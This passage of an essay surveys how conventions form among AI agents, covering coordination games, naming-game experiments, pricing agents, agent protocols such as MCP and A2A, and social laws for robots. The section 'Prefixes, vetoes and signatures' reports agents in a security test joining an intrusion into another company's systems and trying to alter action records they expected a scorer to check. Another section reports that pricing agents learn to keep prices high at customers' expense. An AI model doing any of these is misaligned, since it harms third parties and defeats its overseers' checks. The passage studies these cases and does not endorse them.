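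The words in a game can help or hinder coordination. In another game, programs written by different models coordinated almost perfectly because they all matched letters to numbers in the usual order, with A for 1 and C for 2. Some programs tried the same idea in Cat & Dog, putting "cat" first because it comes before "dog" in the alphabet. But an agent reading the rules in German would put the dog first, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. The newcomer to Oberlin faced a similar problem when she had to decide which past calls resembled the present one. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) note in *From Signals to Structure* that when language models invent their own code, they attach the new signals to meanings they already know, so shared meanings matter even then.

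Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same short set of written principles, instructing it to avoid any code or division of roles that could be swapped for an equally good one. This puts the idea behind other-play into words. With these principles, models consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. The principles reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

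The principles keep agents who are strangers from assuming a convention they don't share, but they sometimes made agents too cautious to create one. When agents played many rounds together, they kept taking the safe option instead of using the early rounds to establish a code. In a game where a bridge collapses if two players stay on it together, each agent waited for the other to go first.

### Beauty contests and bubbles

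Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about how people play economists' games. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues had several models play versions of the number game in which the target is a fraction of the average. Most models chose lower numbers than people had in the same experiments, closer to the equilibrium of zero, though a lower number isn't always better in a large group. The models also adjusted their choices to the kind of opponent they faced.

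With only two players and a target of two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins. If one player writes 20 and the other writes 30, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is closer to 20. A player who writes 0 therefore can't lose. The models missed this strategy, as most people do. They may have done well in the larger game partly because it often appears in textbooks, and then applied the same layered reasoning to the two-player game, which doesn't need it.

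In 2025, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Cars Hommes published a test of language models in the kind of market forecasting experiment that Hommes had earlier run with people. When the models were set to give more varied answers and had a memory of only three rounds, they reproduced the broad difference between markets where high forecasts raise the price and markets where high forecasts lower it. Like people, the models did not simply forecast the correct price, but their forecasts differed less from one another than people's did.

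Language models behaved less like people in a trading experiment that Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported the same year. The experiment used a type of market known for producing bubbles among human traders, even though the traders can work out what the asset is worth. The models mostly traded close to that value, and any bubbles were small.

Whether models reproduce human bubbles therefore seems to depend on the market and on how researchers set up the models. Human writing contains both examples of people following the crowd and economists' explanations of why they shouldn't, and a model may draw on either. Like the earlier experiments with people, neither experiment with models tests the uncertainty that Keynes described.

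### When agreement is weak evidence

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that agreement among AI agents may provide little independent evidence, because agents that look independent may share models, training data and systematic errors. For example, if a hundred copies of a model all tell an engineer that a bridge is safe, they may agree because it is safe or because they all learned the same mistaken rule.

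The objection applies to different models as well as to copies. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Some of this overlap might come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

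Such overlap could make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and random, both are right 64 per cent of the time and they agree on a wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose they tend to find the same questions hard, so that both are right 72 per cent of the time and both are wrong 12 per cent of the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer 7.2 per cent of the time, and an answer they agree on is right 91 per cent of the time. If they are exact copies that always give the same answer, that answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as for one model alone.

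Shared training can make coordination easier when a convention contains only expectations about others. Two robots that meet in a narrow warehouse aisle need to pass on the same side, and either side would work. If both run the same model and it reliably chooses the left, they can pass without negotiating or having met before. Their agreement isn't evidence that the left is better, but they only need to choose the same side. Such agreement doesn't help the engineer, because the bridge can collapse however well the models agree about it. Running the same model also doesn't guarantee that the robots will agree, as GPT-5.2 showed when it played Cat & Dog with a copy of itself.

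Törnberg suggests choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's judgment before it sees the others'. Voting before anyone chose a restaurant would have helped the diners in the same way. But greater independence can make coordination harder. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, replacing a copy with a different model reduced successful matches from 72 to 53 per cent.

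## Conventions that AI agents form among themselves

Two agents that give different answers at first can still settle on the same answer if they keep playing. People in the naming game did this without a leader and without trying to reach general agreement. Ashery and colleagues gave language models a similar game to see whether they would do the same.

### Agreeing on a letter

Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. They both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt listed its last five rounds, with both agents' choices and the score. The prompt did not mention a group, and no agent earned anything extra if all 24 agreed.

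Ashery and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, the groups came to use a single letter. Three of the models agreed by about round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24. Groups also agreed when they could choose from the whole alphabet, but they always settled on A, which individual agents already strongly preferred.

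### A bias that single agents did not show

Some of the ten letters won much more often than others. If they were interchangeable, each would win in about one group out of ten. The order of the letters can't explain the difference, because the researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every step. The preferences of individual agents explain only part of it. Individual Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference among the letters before they had any memory of play, yet groups of them still favoured some letters over others.

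The researchers looked for the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first move, which is too close to half to count as a preference. After a match they nearly always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. If the same two agents met again straight after a mismatch, both would switch and mismatch again. In a group of 24, an agent's next partner is usually a different agent, so switching amounts to copying the last partner's letter.

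The bias appeared on the third move. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next about 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, so that an agent had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85 per cent of the time. Across all histories, the agents chose M on about 56 per cent of third moves. They therefore matched on M more often, and since they repeated whatever had matched, M usually became the convention.

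Q and M are interchangeable under the rules of this game, as left and right are in the driving game. The model doesn't treat them alike, but a researcher who tested only single agents with no memory would miss this. Groups were also biased when the names were random strings and when the researchers reworded the prompt.

### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger groups. Running a language model for every choice would have taken too long, so they first recorded each model's probability of choosing each of two words, given every possible memory. An agent that remembers up to five rounds of a two-word game can have 1,365 different memories. They then simulated agents that chose words with the recorded probabilities.

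One study used pairs of words that people care about, such as "her" and "his". Individual agents from four models had nearly identical preferences between these two words, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. A group could also reverse its members' individual preference. Single copies of Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

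As groups grew, their choices became easier to predict. When groups of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent in small groups to 100 per cent in very large ones. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time will give a majority of heads in about 69 per cent of sets of 25 tosses, but in 99.9 per cent of sets of 1,001. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and a slight bias in the model decides it.

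The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer might therefore test twenty agents and get results that seem random, then find that a thousand agents make the same choice every time. However, large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never settled on either "old" or "young".

These conventions could not contain knowledge of the world, because no word was better than another. They reflected what agents expected others to choose and how the model responds to particular words. Human conventions might also reflect how the players respond to words, but a human group mixes many people's habits, whereas all the agents in each of these groups used the same model.

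### How far the letter game can be trusted

The design of the experiment limits what it can show about agents doing real work. The prompt described 100 rounds with a single partner, although partners kept changing. It also cast the model as an outside observer predicting a player's next choice. The model had to answer before giving its reasons, so it could not work through the choice in writing first, which many newer models do. All four models date from 2023 and 2024.

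Other models also reach agreement. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with several models. All agreed in every run except the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which agreed in two runs out of three. In the standard naming game, simulated players with no language model typically need about 2,076 interactions to agree. The fastest model needed roughly 74. These results support the finding that models can form conventions, but they do not show whether agents would do so when their choices had consequences.

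### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Among people, about a quarter of the group had to persist with a new name before the rest adopted it. Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test with AI agents, some of which always used the same letter. The share needed to change the convention depended heavily on which letter the group was already using. In a group of 48 copies of Llama 3, a single agent (about 2 per cent) could overturn the weaker convention. Overturning the stronger convention in a group of Llama 2 agents took 67 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even without any agents that always used the other one.

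*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured these thresholds for every pair in several sets of names, using four more models. With a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent of the group could move the rest from one particular name to another, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent. For another pair, the thresholds were closer, at 21 and 29 per cent. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and no number of committed agents could reverse them. The thresholds also varied with group size until the group was large.

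In the example of programs A and B, people left one convention more easily than the other because the programs had different payoffs. Here every name has the same payoff, so the difference must come from the model. How firmly a group holds a convention is therefore no evidence that the convention is good. A convention's strength also depends on its rival, since it may resist one and give way at once to another.

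Researchers have mostly tested groups of identical agents, and a mixed group might have quite different thresholds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports a run in which six committed agents out of 24, the same share as in the human experiment, changed a convention after 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent. The researchers chose this single run of one model as an illustration, so it can't show that a quarter is a general threshold for agents.

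### What agents need to remember

An agent can keep to a convention only if it has some record of it. Talebirad and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in a 200-round signalling game between two copies of GPT-5.4 mini. Both agents saw four objects, such as a small red circle, but only the sender knew which was the target. It sent a short string of letters, and the receiver guessed the target. The letters had no agreed meanings at first, so the receiver started with a one-in-four chance of being right.

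All the agents could see their last 20 rounds. Some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after every round. There were eight possible objects, and the researchers varied how many different messages the sender could use. The table shows how often the receiver was right in the last 50 rounds.

| Possible messages | Private notebook | Last 20 rounds only |
|---|---|---|
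| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 76% | 58% |

Having only eight messages for eight objects made mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the sender starts using the same message for a small red circle and a large one. With 25 messages, it can give one of the circles any of many unused messages, but with eight, it has to find the only unused one, and the receiver has to work out what has changed. Pairs rarely managed this, so such a mistake in the first few rounds tended to last for the rest of the game.

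With 27 possible messages, Talebirad and colleagues also gave agents a list of ten slots that they could edit one at a time. Agents with this list did worse than agents with no extra memory (53 per cent against 66) because old and contradictory entries piled up. Adding a space for general lessons lowered the figure to 46 per cent. By round 30, agents had filled that space with advice already in their instructions, such as reusing codes that worked.

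A public board produced the best results in this comparison, 83 per cent. Software listed on it which messages had succeeded for which objects, and both agents could read it. This avoided the problem of the islanders who learned about the new driving rule by private letter. With the private notebook, senders sometimes gave an old message a new meaning, which made the receiver's experience misleading. Most of these figures come from only three runs each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

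Copying can make a convention more widely shared without making it more useful. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports on neural networks, not language models, that were trained from scratch to describe pictures to one another. Agents that never imitated others succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time but scored only 68 out of 100 for using the same words. With a little imitation, that score rose to 83 and success dipped to 97.4 per cent. With the strongest imitation, the score reached 87 but success fell to 89 per cent.

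### High prices as a convention

A convention can benefit the people who follow it and harm everyone else. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road set their prices each week. Each earns 10 if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2.

In any single week, a station earns more with the low price whatever the other does. But the two will compete again in later weeks, so each could charge the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price from then on. If a pound earned next week is worth *d* pounds today, a station that sticks to the high price earns a total worth 10/(1 − *d*) today. One that undercuts earns 14 now and 6 every week after that, which is worth 14 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*). Sticking to the high price is better if *d* is more than one half.

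Always charging the low price is also an equilibrium, so the high price fits Schotter's definition of a convention. Each owner keeps to it knowing how the other would respond to a cut. The owners profit from this convention at motorists' expense.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn such a practice. The programs used Q-learning, trying out prices and updating their estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that how long such prices last depends on the timing of moves and on what the programs can observe.

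Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and inferred from price patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. The researchers could not observe how the software worked.

Language models can reach high prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents did so quickly, without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Language models can also divide up a market. In a 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to repeat, firms run by models came to concentrate on different products without communicating.

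These practices may be less robust when the agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents, and reports that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. Suppose one petrol station has a *d* of 0.8 and the other 0.4. The patient station would earn 50 by keeping the high price and 38 by undercutting. The impatient one would earn 16.7 by keeping the high price and 18 by undercutting, so it undercuts, and the patient one can't sustain the high price alone.

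The Q-learning programs learned from many trials with observable results, which is how a practice can come to contain knowledge. But profit was the only result available to them, so they learned what made money for the sellers. Like the successful groups in Hayek's account, they succeeded because of what they had learned, but they did so at the customers' expense.

### Prefixes, vetoes and signatures

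In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began exchanging messages during a test of computer-security skills that required them to work separately. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into another company's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated together. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares their findings with research on how people communicate in disasters.

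The agents shared a space that nobody managed, and they developed conventions for using it. They had set ways of identifying themselves, replying and marking different types of message. They used the words HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage shared resources, and at least once an agent vetoed another's proposal. Many agents began their messages with "zz" so that their messages would appear first in their reading tool, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

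The prefix worked because of how the tool sorted its entries, so it contained a little knowledge of the world. An agent that copied it would benefit without knowing why it worked, as Hayek's farmers benefit from a sowing date they can't explain. HOLD was closer to Lewis's conventions, since it protected a resource only if other agents looked for the word and respected it. But the choice of word was not wholly arbitrary, because a newcomer that knew English could guess its meaning more easily than that of a letter such as Q.

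The "zz" prefix spread from one agent to the others. Other conventions were invented independently by several agents. For example, some agents set up individual mailboxes without having seen another agent do it. Simon points out that this could reflect shared training, similar instructions or what the same tools allowed them all to do. Copies of a model often behave alike without communicating, so a practice found throughout a group of copies may not have spread from agent to agent.

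The investigators found that agents followed the conventions in many cases, but sometimes came into conflict and overwrote one another's work. One agent came to direct hundreds of others, although it had no means of making them obey. Simon says that nobody has yet systematically analysed how often agents complied or how they responded to violations. It is therefore too early to call these conventions norms.

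Names caused trouble because any agent could write under any name. One agent recorded that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to use digital signatures. An agent signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key wrote it. About nineteen agents published keys, and the record contains several hundred signed messages. Agents did not always check the signatures, and it is unclear whether signing improved their coordination.

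### A shared belief that was false

The agents also organised their work around the mistaken belief that an automatic scorer would read the records of their actions and judge whether they had solved the task legitimately. The scorer existed but never made this check. The agents had taken the idea from the test's documentation and then confirmed it to one another. Some tried to alter the records they expected the scorer to read.

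Simon explains the mistake using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is causally connected to the fact that makes it true. Many of the agents' confirmations had no such connection. A signature would show which agent had made the claim but not whether it was true.

The diners who followed one another into a restaurant made a similar error, although each of them at least had a private tip. The agents' experience was also unlikely to correct them, because the scorer never checked how an agent had solved the task. An agent that prepared for the check and one that ignored it would have received the same result. Hayek observed in 1937 that people's plans can fit together for a long time if they never get the chance to discover their mistakes.

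The evidence has serious gaps. OpenAI has not released the full transcripts and could remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators relied partly on automated tools and warned that their analysis might exaggerate how far the agents coordinated. Simon worked only from published accounts, which do not show how often agents challenged a false claim instead of accepting it. The case shows that agents can build working conventions while agreeing on something untrue, but not how common this is.

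### Norms on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that resembles Reddit, offers a much larger public record. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month in early 2026. They report that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examines posts that tell other agents to do something. Posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely to attract replies that enforced a norm.

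*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by contrast, reports that the agents it covers ignored feedback and did not adapt to the agents they interacted with. Their writing seemed to depend on their underlying model or initial instructions. They had no shared memory of their society and often made up the influential members they named. Another study, which Simon summarises, found that most agents never returned to their own discussions and that most comments did not engage with the argument of the post they answered.

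Both sets of findings could be true. Suppose a thousand agents warn others not to run unfamiliar code. They may have learned this from one another on Moltbook, or their developers may have trained them to give such warnings anywhere. The posts would look the same in both cases, but the agents would have formed a norm among themselves only in the first. Researchers could tell the difference by comparing agents before and after they joined a community, or by placing copies of one agent in communities with different habits. According to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), none of the early studies traced the patterns they found to how the agents were built.

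### Whether anything has to be at stake

Simon suggests that the July agents coordinated more than those on Moltbook because they had a hard task to work on together. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also had to work together in Silo-Bench, a set of test problems in which the necessary information was divided among them. They exchanged plenty of messages but often failed to combine the information, and groups of fifty or more never solved the hardest problems.

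Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, varied the stakes in a controlled experiment that put six agents in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a small amount every time it used its language model, so an agent that earned none would run out and drop out within 13 days. Agents could earn energy by solving computer-security problems, but only three were available each day. They could also send one another energy, although nobody told them to trade or help.

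In the twelve main worlds, agents made 86 energy transfers. Many went to an agent that had too little energy for the next day's charge, and nearly all of these transfers were large enough to cover it. Agents also made loans and exchanged votes for access to work. In a separate world with no problems to solve, they sent 76 public messages but no energy. In four other worlds, energy was only a number on a screen and running out had no effect. Agents made 1 transfer there, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered.

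Agents in those four worlds still competed for work and made 36 promises to give one another access to it. They kept nine and clearly broke one. So the threat of dropping out seems to have mattered for sharing energy but not for bargaining over tasks. The experiment can show which practices appear under which conditions, but six agents and 25 days are too few to test whether those practices would improve over generations, as Hayek's theory requires.

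The agents' promises also depended on the powers that the researchers had built into the world. In half of the main worlds, the agents elected one agent to assign the day's problems, and they promised access to work ten times. In the other half, they held the same elections, but the software assigned the problems at random, so the winner had no work to give out, and no agent promised any.

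## Whether rules for AI agents can be designed in advance

Zhang and Shang's experiment suggests that people who build a setting for agents influence which practices develop there, even if they write no rules of conduct. They can also write rules before the agents start. Computer scientists were studying how to do this in the early 1990s, with robots that had to share a building.

### Traffic laws for robots

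A project at Stanford University planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots and let members of the department program them individually. If one person planned every movement, she might have to start again whenever somebody added a robot. Robots that had no common rules and negotiated each time two of them were about to collide might spend nearly all their time negotiating.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed a course between these extremes. Their "social law" restricts what agents may do, and every programmer accepts it in advance. If all robots must keep to the right of a path, programmers give up use of the left but can rule out head-on collisions without negotiation.

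They worked out laws of this kind for a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. Each robot moves one square at a time towards a randomly assigned destination, and no two robots may occupy the same square. If the robots can't sense one another, the law sends them all around a single loop that passes through every square. They move at the same pace, so they never collide. But on a grid 100 squares wide, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to take 9,999 steps.

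Robots that can sense the neighbouring squares can follow a much better law, which lays a network of one-way streets over the grid. The first robot to reach a junction crosses first, and each robot chooses its own route. If the grid is large and has few robots for its size, a trip that would take a robot *t* steps alone takes about *t* + 2*n* steps, where *n* is the grid's width in squares. On a grid 1,000 squares wide, a trip of 1,000 steps would take roughly 3,000, compared with up to nearly a million under the winding-path law.

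Most of this law resembles human traffic rules, but it also requires a robot in the blocks between the streets to stop and wait for a fixed period even if nothing is in its way. The wait limits the energy that robots waste by stopping and starting. A programmer could obey the rule without knowing this, much as Hayek's farmers sowed late without knowing about the frost. In the robots' case, though, somebody did know the reason and had proved that the rule worked.

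### How hard it is to find a good law

Shoham and Tennenholtz also defined the problem in general terms. A social law is a list of actions, each paired with a condition under which it is forbidden. The designer picks out the situations that agents may want to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any of these situations can make a plan that is certain to get it to any of the others, whatever other agents do within the law. The law must forbid enough to stop other agents from ruining the plan, but still allow the actions the plan needs.

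If a law can either allow or forbid each of 30 combinations of action and situation, there are 2^30 possible laws, or about a billion. With 60 combinations, there are about a billion billion. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution fairly quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case.

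The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer has to solve the problem only once unless the system changes. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identified conditions under which it becomes much easier. Sometimes the designer doesn't need to search. For example, anyone can see without simulating every route that keeping right prevents head-on collisions.

Hayek's objection to central planning applies to the proof's assumption that the designer has a complete list of the situations, actions and goals. A warehouse manager may have such a list, but nobody has one for agents that buy, sell and negotiate on behalf of thousands of different companies.

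A designer who cannot foresee everything can at least forbid as little as possible. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) studied laws that let agents achieve their goals with the fewest constraints. Such a law gives an agent the most room to change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change, without getting in the way of others. A robot that only has to keep right can take on a delivery that nobody had thought of when the law was written, whereas a robot that has to follow the winding path has no choice about any step.

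The early theory also assumed that agents would obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational to follow some of them. No robot gains by driving on the left when the others keep right. But Shoham and Tennenholtz had also suggested laws for shared workshops, such as returning tools to their places. Suppose returning a tool takes a robot one minute and saves the next robot five. A programmer who cares only about her own robot will leave that step out, like the household that stays at home while its neighbours clear the ditch. A designed rule, like an inherited one, therefore needs enforcement unless following it is an equilibrium.

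### What today's protocols settle

Today's agent protocols regulate much less than those traffic laws did. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, explains that developers previously had to write a separate connection for each pairing of a model and a service. Connecting 20 models to 50 services would take 1,000 connections that way, but only 70 with a shared protocol, because each model and each service needs just one.

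MCP fixes the form of a request. A service lists its tools, giving the name, description and accepted inputs of each. An agent calls a tool by sending the tool's name and inputs in that form. Since July 2026, each request has also identified the sender, the version of the protocol it uses and the features it supports.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers exchanges between agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. For example, a shop's agent could read the cards of several delivery agents and pass a parcel to one of them. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, the companies behind the agents don't have to reveal how the agents work internally.

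Some of the conventions these protocols set are as arbitrary as which side of the road to drive on. Before version 1.0 of A2A, an agent sent "working" to report that it was busy with a task. It now sends "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* warns developers that the change affects every program they wrote to read such messages. Neither wording is better, but a program written to read one can fail when it receives the other. Version 1.0 also lets agents negotiate which version to use, so, unlike Swedish drivers, they don't all have to switch on the same day.

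Other parts reflect what developers have learned from use. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that MCP's designers had in mind a single application talking to a program on the same computer, where keeping one continuous connection open made sense. Companies then began to run MCP on many servers at once. Each new request had to return to the server that had the records of earlier ones, or all the servers had to share their records. *The age of stateless MCP* (Toniato, 2026) says that the problem became obvious as these services moved from demonstrations into real use. The July 2026 revision removed the sessions, so any server can now handle any request.

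MCP's maintainers thus corrected a design mistake within 20 months. They could do this because overloaded servers are noticed quickly and because someone had the authority to change the rules for everybody. The revision also made things harder for applications that need to remember earlier requests, which now have to manage that themselves.

### What the protocols leave open

A message can follow a protocol and still cause an expensive mistake. @IT's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所* describes a hypothetical case that Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation presented at a conference in Tokyo. A customer is owed 48 dollars, and the order record correctly says 4,800 cents. The agent passes the number to the refund tool without the word "cents", so the tool pays out 4,800 dollars. The tool's designer could prevent this error by requiring a unit, but only if she anticipated it, and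 no general protocol can list every such assumption.

The protocols also include few rules about what agents owe one another. A2A lets a delivery agent accept a task and later report that the task failed, but it doesn't specify who pays for the lost parcel. Developers are writing more protocols to cover some of these matters. For example, Google Cloud and PayPal are using the Agent Payments Protocol to add payment authorization to A2A exchanges.

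Another gap is that others can't tell from an agent's card whether to trust the agent. Since version 1.0, an agent's operator can sign its card cryptographically, so that others can check who issued it. But the signature, like those that OpenAI's agents adopted in July, doesn't show whether the agent is good at the work it offers, such as translation.

These gaps are partly deliberate. A protocol that fixed the meaning of every refund, the penalty for every failure and the standard for every translation would suit far fewer users. A2A's maintainers want it to handle collaboration and leave clear places for other protocols to connect. This approach follows the same principle as a minimal social law, and it leaves much to conventions, contracts and courts.

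### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic donated MCP when the foundation started in December 2025. A2A followed in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. The foundation has a governing board, a technical committee and working groups. By October it had 305 member organisations, many of them competitors.

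Shared control matters because a protocol is more useful when more people adopt it, and companies hesitate to rely on rules that a rival can rewrite. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that direct competitors will support a protocol together only if none of them controls it. IBM merged its own protocol for communication between agents into A2A in August 2025.

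MCP is widely used. @IT reports that developers download its main software kits nearly 500 million times a month. Pinterest estimates that its roughly 66,000 monthly uses of MCP tools save 7,000 hours of work, or about six minutes per use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps.

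These figures come mostly from organisations that promote or use the protocols. Download counts exaggerate the number of users because automated systems often download the same software each time they rebuild a program. The 98-fold increase does not show the starting level.

A protocol can also be widely used without being well designed, since people can get stuck with a worse one, like program B. When MCP joined the foundation, InfoQ (2025) quoted a sceptic who thought it had not yet proved robust or mature enough. The heavy traffic since then is some evidence against that view, but much of it may come from developers who chose MCP because everyone else had.

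### Hayek among the programmers

Some programmers had taken up Hayek's ideas long before these protocols existed. In "Markets and Computation: Agoric Open Systems" (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler argued that large computer systems face a problem like the one Hayek saw in economic planning. A central program that allocates memory and processing time has no way to measure how much each task is worth. They proposed that programs buy these resources from one another, so that prices could indicate each task's worth.

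A companion essay applied this to memory. Each piece of data incurs rent for the space it takes up. Programs that need the data cover the rent, and the system deletes the data when nobody pays any more, so no part of the system has to keep track of which programs are using which data.

Miller and Drexler thought order would require some design, because someone had to make sure that programs could own things, exchange them and keep others from interfering. Programmers already had a tool for this called encapsulation, which hides a program's data so that other programs can change it only by making a proper request. Miller and Drexler compared it to property rights. Both let people plan how to use what they control without knowing everyone else's plans.

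Bill Tulloh and Mark Miller developed the comparison in "Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries" (2006). An abstraction boundary separates what a program does for others from how it does it. A programmer who calls a program to sort a list of names only has to know what to give it and what she will get back. If the program's author finds a faster method, he can switch to it without telling her. Tulloh and Miller argued that human institutions separate people's plans in a similar way. A shopkeeper who accepts a bank card, for instance, doesn't have to know how the bank keeps its accounts.

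An agent card is a boundary of this kind. The delivery company can replace its model, its software or its whole method, as long as its agent still does what the card describes. Each company can experiment behind its own boundary, and others can choose whichever agent serves them best. This weakens the contrast between designed and grown rules, because a designed protocol can allow practices that nobody designed. But somebody still has to decide where the boundary goes, and the refund case shows how misunderstandings can still occur across it.

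### Protocols that agents negotiate

A more flexible arrangement would let agents write their own protocols. Samuele Marro and colleagues built such a system, called Agora, and described it in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents that have never dealt with each other start in ordinary language, which can express almost anything but requires a language model to read every message. If they often exchange the same kind of message, they agree on a written protocol. Each agent then has its model write a short program to handle those messages, and uses the model again only when something unusual happens.

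Suppose an exchange in ordinary language costs 3 pence, an exchange through the short program costs almost nothing, and negotiating the protocol costs 60 pence. The negotiation pays for itself after 20 exchanges. Negotiating would make sense for a restaurant and its regular delivery service but not for a traveller who books one hotel room.

Each message includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the protocol's text, so both agents can check that they have the same text. They can also pass protocols to other agents. In a demonstration with 100 agents and 1,000 requests, Agora cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language throughout.

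Agora avoids the difficulty models had in Cat & Dog, where they had to guess each other's code without discussing it. It also fits Hayek's account of local knowledge, since the agents that know what they need from each other write the protocol. But matching fingerprints prove only that two agents have the same text, and two models could still read "deliver by Friday" differently and write programs that conflict. The demonstration measured cost among agents that wanted to cooperate, so it can't show what would happen if one agent tried to negotiate a protocol that cheated the other.

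### Learning to enforce rules

Agents may also have to learn which rules the others will enforce. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield studied this in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), distinguishing important rules from "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anybody's welfare, such as a rule about which colour to wear.

Silly rules can help newcomers learn whether a community punishes people who break its rules. Suppose a newcomer needs to see about ten violations to judge. If there is one important rule and someone breaks it every 50 days, she will wait 500 days. If there are also nine silly rules that people break equally often, she will wait 50. In the researchers' simulations, communities with silly rules recovered better from unfounded doubts about enforcement and adapted more readily when enforcement really had become unreliable.

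In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues tested a related idea with agents that learned by trial and error. The agents gathered berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. In some versions, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it received a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing marked agents.

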